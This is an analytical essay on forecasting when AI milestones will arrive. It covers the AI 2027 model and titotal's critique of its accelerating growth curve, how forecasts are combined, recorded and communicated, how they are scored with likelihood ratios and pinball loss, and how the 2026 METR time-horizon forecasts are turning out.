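The AI Futures Project thinks that forecasts based on the brain's computing power have a surprisingly good record. Ray Kurzweil has predicted 2029 since 1999, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, has given even odds by 2028 since 2001. But Hans Moravec first published a date of 2010, in 1988, and later moved it to 2040. The record is good mainly compared with what most other people were saying at the time.

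### The dispute over the shape of growth

The model published with *AI 2027* measured progress towards a superhuman coder by "time horizon", METR's measure of the longest coding tasks that an AI can do reliably, timed by how long they take people. In April 2025 the horizon at 80% reliability was about 15 minutes. Lifland thought that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 10 years, while the co-author Nikola Jurkovic thought 1.5 months would be enough. The model assigned a probability of about 40% to the horizon doubling at a steady rate and another 40% to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

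In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique, arguing that the assumed shape of growth was driving the result. If the first doubling takes T months, the next takes 0.9T, then 0.81T, and so on. The time for n doublings is

T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1,

which never exceeds 10T. The authors' central value for T was 4.5 months, so the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, wherever it starts. The table leaves out any further speed-up from AI helping with research, and counts a year of work as 2,000 hours.

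| Growth in time horizon | Steady doublings | Each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes to 1.5 months | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes to 10 years | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds to 10 years | 234 months | 45 months |

The last row is included because someone ran the simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date was still in 2026, although the median moved to 2035. On the accelerating curve, an AI sixty billion times further from the goal reaches it only eight months later. The difference between Lifland's threshold and Jurkovic's, which seems enormous, also shifts the arrival date by only eight months.

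METR's data were not enough to determine which shape was right. Titotal fitted two accelerating curves to the data, each with three adjustable numbers, and the fits were almost equally good. One curve reached an infinite horizon by 2030, while the other reached a horizon of only a few months by then. The original model also included no uncertainty in the 10%, although that figure was among the most influential inputs.

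Titotal also criticised the formula for the feedback from AI to AI research. Extended back to 2022, it gave a research speed multiplier of about 0.6, which would mean that AI tools were slowing researchers down. Jurkovic's own estimate was that the tools had made progress 3% to 30% faster. A formula that gives too low a value for the past and the correct value for today rises too steeply, so it will probably give too high a value for the future.

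Lifland and Kokotajlo accepted some of the errors and paid titotal $500 for finding them. Their full reply, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, disagreed with most of the criticisms and denied that the errors made the model bad. Titotal had objected to people basing life decisions on such a poorly supported model. Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that the alternative to modelling is "vibes", and that vibes plus a model are better than vibes alone. This is a reasonable defence of building a model, but it doesn't justify giving 40% to one curve.

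The AI Futures Project's best argument for the accelerating curve is conceptual. It expects that some AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of any length, and argues that a trend that gets there has to reach infinity at a finite date. A reader with a physics background replied that an AI needs only a longer horizon than anyone achieves in a career, perhaps ten years, and that steady doublings would pass that point without ever becoming infinite. The AI Futures Project agreed that steady growth with a lower threshold was a reasonable view. The growth curve and the threshold therefore have to be chosen together, because someone who switches to steady growth but keeps a threshold chosen for the accelerating curve will get a date that is too late.

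Later figures from the modellers and others support titotal's main point. In the December 2025 model, Kokotajlo's date for the Automated Coder would have been 2034 with steady growth, five years later than with acceleration. In the comments on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), one of the modellers reported that the milestone fell in January 2040 when growth was nearly steady, with each doubling taking 99% as long as the last. Kwa found that changing this input alone could move the date from 2028 to 2049.

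The December model also put full coding automation three to five years later than the old one had. The five-year figure compares the two models with accelerating growth, and the AI Futures Project broke it down by cause. About two years came from a smaller boost to research from AI before full automation. The old model had contained an unnoticed assumption that progress does not get harder as the easy ideas run out, and a bug had exaggerated the boost from partly automated research. Slower growth in computing power and staff added about a year, and counting the computing power that experiments need added about another. Changes to other inputs made up the remaining year. The largest correction was therefore to the feedback that titotal had criticised, and the model kept the accelerating curve.

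By August 2026, the group listed the disagreement over acceleration among the "huge weaknesses" of using time horizons, and it preferred to use the speed-up in coding. It expects some acceleration in that measure too, but the arrival date depends much less on it.

### The date at median inputs and the median date

A modeller can get a central date either by setting every input to its median and running the model once, or by running a Monte Carlo simulation and taking the median of the resulting dates. The AI Futures Project warns that the two dates can differ significantly in its own model.

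The date calculated from median inputs matches the median simulated date when the wait is a product of independent lognormal inputs, as in the example with 21 months, or when only one input is uncertain and raising it always moves the date in the same direction. Adding stages together makes the two dates differ. Suppose five stages must follow one another, each with a lognormal length, a median of one year and a log standard deviation of 1. With every stage at its median, the total is five years. In a simulation the median total is about seven, because a stage can overrun by several years but can't finish more than a year early. A second version of the *AI 2027* model added up stages in this way.

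A choice between two growth curves is a different problem because it has no median. *AI 2027* reported one date for each curve in the time-horizon version of its model.

| Model, date of superhuman coder | Every input at its median | Median of the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, accelerating growth | January 2027 | 2027 for all curves together |
| *AI 2027*, steady growth | September 2028 | 2027 for all curves together |
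| December 2025 model | December 2031 | about 2032 |

In the newest of these models the two methods nearly agree, at least for this milestone and with Lifland's inputs, but nobody can count on that in advance. The forecast to report is the median of the simulations, because it accounts for the uncertainty in each input. A single run at median inputs is better for explaining why a date has changed, and such runs were used to break down the five-year difference.

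### From the model's output to a forecast

For their August 2026 forecasts, the authors ran the full model three times, with different evidence for how capable an Automated Coder would have to be. One version used the speed-up in coding, another METR's time horizons, and another the revenue of the leading AI company. Each author then chose weights and combined the results:

F(t) = w₁F₁(t) + w₂F₂(t) + w₃F₃(t).

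This is a weighted average of probabilities, so the combined forecast would be wide if the methods disagreed. The methods gave surprisingly similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. Their agreement deserves only limited weight, because all three use the same projections of computing power and staff, and the same people guessed the inputs. The authors said they had tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, with one exception for Lifland, but admitted they might have unconsciously leaned towards their existing views.

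Kokotajlo also made a rougher check, again dividing a distance by a speed. The *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, put automated coding 1.75 years later, at the start of 2027. At 75% of that pace it would take 2.3 years and arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% it would take 2.9 years and arrive in early 2028. Partly because of this check, Kokotajlo moved the model's date one month earlier.

With Halstead's inputs, the model gave a 70% chance of the Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this too confident and cut the figures to 60% and 80%, partly because of unknown factors and the possibility that unreliable judgement or poor alignment would hold AI coders back even after they had enough technical skill. However, Halstead also expected more spending on computing power than the model assumed, which pointed to an earlier date.

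The cut is about ten points in both places, but it affects the late part of the curve much more. The chance of no Automated Coder by 2035 nearly doubles, from a little over 10% to 20%. On lognormal curves through each pair of points, the median moves about six months later, while the 90th percentile moves from about 2035 to the early 2040s. A forecaster can get almost the same figures by assigning a one-in-eight chance that the model is wrong in some way that delays the milestone beyond 2035. Multiplying 70% and 90% by seven-eighths gives 61% and 79%. Stating the adjustment this way gives readers a specific assumption to dispute.

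Lifland's adjustments in December 2025 were also mostly towards later dates. He moved the model's median for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032 because of possible mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data, and he moved the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. He chose later dates partly because of his experience with the earlier model. In April 2025 one version of it had given December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but Lifland had chosen 2030, and by December 2025 he thought 2030 was the better estimate.

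Unknown problems aren't always a reason to choose a later date. For AGI, Lifland's January 2026 median was about a year and a half earlier than the model's output, because the model left out AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. In December, Kokotajlo kept the model's median but widened the forecast in both directions, with a 9% chance of "things going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of no AGI even in 2050. Widening the forecast this way is a sensible default for someone who distrusts a model but doesn't know which way it is wrong.

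## Writing the forecast down and judging it later

The forecaster in the running example may wait decades for the result, and by then few people will remember what the forecast assumed. A written record preserves those assumptions. For a milestone in AI, it could look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Milestone | One AI system that does every kind of intellectual job at least as well as the best human experts |
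| Who decides | Three named judges, by majority, who also set the date of arrival |
| Date of the forecast | 1 January 2027 |
| Conditions | None: the dates allow for regulation, war and recession |
| 10th percentile | Spring 2030 |
| 25th percentile | February 2033 |
| Median | January 2039 |
| 75th percentile | July 2050 |
| 90th percentile | March 2070 |
| Chance before 1 January 2030, 2035 and 2050 | 8%, 34% and 74% |
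| Probability of never | 0% |
| Whose uncertainty | One forecaster's own, without other people's disagreement |
| Source of the numbers | Lognormal curve with a median wait of 12 years and a log standard deviation of 1 |

A forecast built by multiplying uncertain inputs also needs a list of those inputs and their correlations.

The 0% is a strong claim. A forecaster who simply hasn't thought about "never" should write "assuming it arrives" next to the percentiles instead.

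A conditional forecast needs a rule for what happens if its condition fails. The AI Futures Project's dates assume that nobody slows AI development down, so if governments do slow it, the forecast no longer applies and nobody can score it. Forecasters should write down in advance how large a slowdown would cancel the forecast. Otherwise, if their dates turn out to be too early, they can always blame some slowdown, however small.

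The definition of the milestone deserves the most work. The forecasting site Metaculus had at least two questions about AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the yearly contest for school students. *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?* (2024) was about large language models that anyone can use. Before the 2025 contest, the quartiles of its community forecast were June 2025, December 2025 and September 2026, with a 9.6% probability on dates after the start of 2030. For *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021), the quartiles were February 2025, April 2026 and March 2028. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold level, but the public could not use either of them. The result therefore settled questions about AI in general, but not these two.

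### Shorter versions

Most readers will never see the full record. The forecaster can give them a shorter version, as long as it includes the milestone and the date of the forecast.

| Version | Wording |
|---|---|
| Three numbers | 25% by early 2033, 50% by 2039, 74% before 2050 |
| Two numbers | 25% by early 2033, 74% before 2050 |
| One sentence | "As of January 2027, I think such an AI is unlikely before 2032 (about 20%) but will probably exist before 2055 (about 80%)." |

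The two-number version leaves out the median because that is the number people most easily mistake for a prediction.

A forecaster can state quartiles without statistical vocabulary. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a forecast of company value per employee in 2026. The median expert gives a 25% chance that it will be $13 million or less, and "a further 25% likelihood" that it will be $21 million or more. "Further" makes it clear that these are separate outcomes, leaving a 50% chance of a value in between.

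The one-sentence version uses the form Adamczewski recommends for summarising the survey of AI researchers, which gives 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103. Ord's sentence for policymakers is that leading AI forecasters can't rule out arrival before 2030 and think it will probably happen before 2040. This is easier to say aloud, but it has no probabilities. The forecaster in the running example, who gives 8% before 2030 and 53% before 2040, could agree with it, and so could someone who gives 30% and 90%. A government should prepare quite differently for those two forecasts. Adding the percentages in brackets would fix this and make the sentence almost no longer.

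Adamczewski's longer version includes how much the experts disagree. The middle half of them gave probabilities from 25% to 100% for automation by 2103. For readers who need something simpler than two probabilities, Adamczewski suggests saying that full automation is "most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103". This wording is the weakest because the period holds only 60% of the probability and the sentence omits the 20% chance of an earlier date, which is what someone preparing for an early arrival most needs to know.

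### How readers understand words and ranges

Research on climate reports supports printing the number next to the word. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that summarises climate science, defines "likely" as a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" as at least 90%, "unlikely" as at most 33% and "very unlikely" as at most 10%. In 2009 David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por asked 223 people to put numbers on these terms in sentences from a panel report. Their answers differed significantly from the official meanings, even when they had the definitions in front of them, and were related to their views on climate change.

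Budescu and colleagues extended the work to 24 countries in 2014. People generally took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. They interpreted the terms more accurately when the numerical range appeared beside the word. If people read AI forecasts the same way, they will take both "unlikely before 2032" and "probably before 2055" to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the forecaster meant, and the forecast will seem vaguer than it is.

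Nathan Dieckmann, Ellen Peters and Robin Gregory found in 2015 that people vary widely in how they imagine probability is spread within a numerical range. Adding a best estimate made more of them imagine something like a bell curve. A bell curve may be fine for a measurement, but most date forecasts have a longer tail on the late side, so someone who hears "2033 to 2050, best estimate 2039" may underestimate how much probability lies in the distant future. A simple graph helps, since Dieckmann and colleagues found that it made people's interpretations more alike.

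In five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues found in 2020 that stating uncertainty reduced trust only slightly, and mostly when it was stated in words instead of numbers. This may reassure forecasters who worry that a range will make them look ignorant, but it is only indirect evidence about forecasts because the experiments were about current facts, such as migration figures. A range of several decades might reduce trust more.

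### When a date passes quietly

A well-calibrated forecaster's 25th percentile date passes before the milestone is reached three times in four, so the forecaster in the running example hasn't made a mistake if February 2033 arrives without the milestone. The passing of the date is still evidence, and comparing two forecasters shows how strong that evidence is.

Suppose one forecaster gave a 10% chance of arrival before 2030 and another gave 60%. If nothing happens, the first had put 90% on the actual outcome and the second 40%. The odds that the first forecaster has the better view therefore rise by a factor of

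0.9 / 0.4 = 2.25.

Suppose one forecaster gave a milestone a 10% chance of arriving within a year, a second gave it 60%, and it didn't arrive. A reader who initially trusted both equally should now be about 69% confident in the first, because the odds have moved by a factor of 0.9/0.4 = 2.25 in that forecaster's favour. If the milestone had arrived, the odds would have moved by a factor of 0.6/0.1 = 6 in favour of the second, which is much stronger evidence. A year without the milestone is usually weak evidence against a forecast unless the forecaster was very confident that it would arrive.

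The ratio needs to be calculated afresh at a later date. If the two forecasters gave 30% and 85% for arrival before 2035, and the milestone has not arrived by then, the ratio is 0.7/0.15, or about 4.7. Multiplying that by the earlier 2.25 would count the years before 2030 twice.

The end of 2027 will bring a test of this kind between Mowshowitz and the AI Futures Project. If, for illustration, Mowshowitz put a 45% probability on a superhuman AI researcher arriving that year and the group put 60%, its absence would favour Mowshowitz by a factor of 1.4, and its arrival would favour the group by a factor of 1.3. Neither result should change anyone's mind much about whose judgement is better, though many people will probably treat it as decisive.

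### Scoring a set of percentiles

Once the milestone has arrived, a reader can score the stated dates with the quantile score, also called the pinball score. For a percentile p with stated date q, and a milestone that arrives at date y, the score is

p × (y − q) if the milestone arrives after q,

(1 − p) × (q − y) if it arrives before q.

Lower scores are better. The score equals the regulator's loss from choosing a planning date, where each idle year adds p and each unprepared year adds 1 − p. Forecasters therefore get the best expected score by giving the percentile they believe.

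Suppose the milestone arrives in January 2037, after a wait of 10 years. The table compares the forecast in the running example with one from a much more confident forecaster, whose quartiles were 3, 4 and 5 years.

| Percentile | Running example (years) | Score | Confident forecaster (years) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25th | 6.1 | 0.25 × 3.9 = 1.0 | 3 | 0.25 × 7 = 1.8 |
| 50th | 12.0 | 0.5 × 2.0 = 1.0 | 4 | 0.5 × 6 = 3.0 |
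| 75th | 23.6 | 0.25 × 13.6 = 3.4 | 5 | 0.75 × 5 = 3.8 |
| Total | | 5.4 | | 8.5 |

The score also rewards a narrow forecast that turns out to be right. If the milestone had arrived in January 2031 instead, the confident forecaster would have scored 0.5 and the running example 10.5.

A forecast can't be scored against the arrival date if the milestone hasn't arrived. The forecasters can solve this by agreeing in advance on a cutoff, say January 2040, and treating any later date, forecast or actual, as the cutoff. Honest percentiles still give the best expected score. If the milestone hasn't arrived by the cutoff, the running example scores 2.2 and the confident forecaster scores 13. This method also works for someone who puts 30% on "never" and so has no 75th percentile.

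When people score many milestones together, using the logarithm of each wait is often better, because otherwise one milestone that arrives decades late can outweigh all the others.

### How many results it takes

One score shows little about a forecaster, because it could easily be luck. Testing calibration requires many forecasts, so that one can check, for example, whether about a quarter of the milestones arrived before their 25th percentile dates.

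With ten independent forecasts, a perfectly calibrated forecaster expects 2.5 milestones to arrive by their 25% dates. But there is a 6% chance of none and an 8% chance of five or more, so even a result that looks terrible would not be very surprising. With 40 forecasts, the observed share still has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. If the milestones really had a 35% chance of arriving by their "25%" dates, a reader would need about 160 resolved forecasts to have an 80% chance of detecting the error with the usual 5% significance test.

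Hardly anyone who forecasts advanced AI has that many forecasts, and the ones they have are not independent. If AI progresses faster than a forecaster expected, many milestones will arrive early together, so 20 of them may provide little more information than three or four unrelated questions. The count should also include every forecast whose 25th percentile date has passed, whether or not the milestone has arrived. Counting only the milestones that have arrived would favour early ones and make almost any forecaster's dates look too late.

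### Gold at the 2025 olympiad

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 people made forecasts about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. About three years later, it could check 38 of the 172 questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the largest surprise was AI reaching gold level at the mathematics olympiad by July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% probability, and experts in the field had given it 8.6%.

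By the ratio rule, this favours the experts by a factor of 8.6/2.3, or about 3.7. Both groups thought the result very unlikely, so the experts were mainly less wrong. The same happened with three sets of test questions for language models.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
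| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

These four questions all depend on how fast language models improved after 2022, so the strength of the evidence is probably closer to that of one or two questions. If the four were independent, their ratios would multiply to about 65, which would be strong evidence for the experts.

The experts did worse than the superforecasters on two questions about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, the median expert expected $3.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about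 equally accurate, so looking only at the AI questions, where the experts did better, or only at these two climate questions would give a misleading comparison.

Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to slightly outperform the no-change rule but not the trend rule. Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with forecasters' estimates of the risk of human extinction and other catastrophes by 2100, so we can't yet use it to judge whose long-range forecasts to trust.

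The next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. If he has said so, the evidence will favour the experts by a factor of 9, but if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.09 (0.99/0.91).

### The time-horizon forecast for the end of 2026

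A forecast by the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel comes due much sooner. In April and May 2026, the institute asked panellists how high METR's time horizon at 80% reliability would get by the end of the year. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The public's median was already too low, and the other two were less than half an hour above METR's new figure.

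The newest evidence suggests that all three were too low. On 20 November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The week is presumably the 50% horizon, METR's usual headline figure, so it needs converting before it can be compared with the panel's forecast.

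| Rough estimate of the 80% horizon | Result |
|---|---|
| One-eighth of a 40-hour week, the approximate ratio of the best 80% and 50% horizons in spring 2026 | 5 hours |
| The May result, doubled every 3.6 months until late November | 11 hours |
| Extrapolation from models' scores on other benchmarks, for 1 September | 26.7 hours |

The last estimate comes from *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026). None of the three estimates is a measurement, and they differ by a factor of five, but even the lowest is well above 3.5 hours, so the panel's medians were almost certainly too low. We would need the panel's upper percentiles, not just its medians, to judge whether it was also overconfident.

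The measure is also uncertain. METR gets both horizons from one fitted curve with two parameters, so a model that improves on very long tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon (METR, 2026). In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error in the human task times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put the May result anywhere from 1.3 to 7 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the older set of tasks. The November update added longer and more open-ended tasks (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). A forecast of a benchmark should therefore specify which version counts and what happens if the benchmark's makers replace it.

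Equal ratios on this scale may not mean equal progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who extended the trend from the first range to the second would overestimate the speed of progress.

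Cotra's forecast of the 50% horizon is easier to score because it came with three percentiles. In January 2026, Cotra gave a 20th percentile of 15 hours for the end of the year, a median of 24 and an 80th percentile of 40. By March, after a new model reached about 12 hours, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called this much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours. If the year ends at the 40 hours or so that Faisal reported, the result will be at January's 80th percentile, and the January forecast will look better than Cotra thought in March. Its median would be too low by a factor of 1.7, while even 100 hours would be too high by a factor of 2.5. A new result in December could still change this. The measurements are also very noisy. METR's 95% interval for the 12-hour model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, far wider than Cotra's range from 15 to 40.

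The choice of tasks matters even more than the noise. Naam used internal data from OpenAI and Google to estimate 80% horizons for AI on their researchers' real work, and got about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google. Critics replied that Anthropic may be far ahead of both, and that some of the real tasks may have been impossible. But if the panel had been asked about everyday research work at these two companies, a forecast of 3.4 hours would have been far too high instead of too low.
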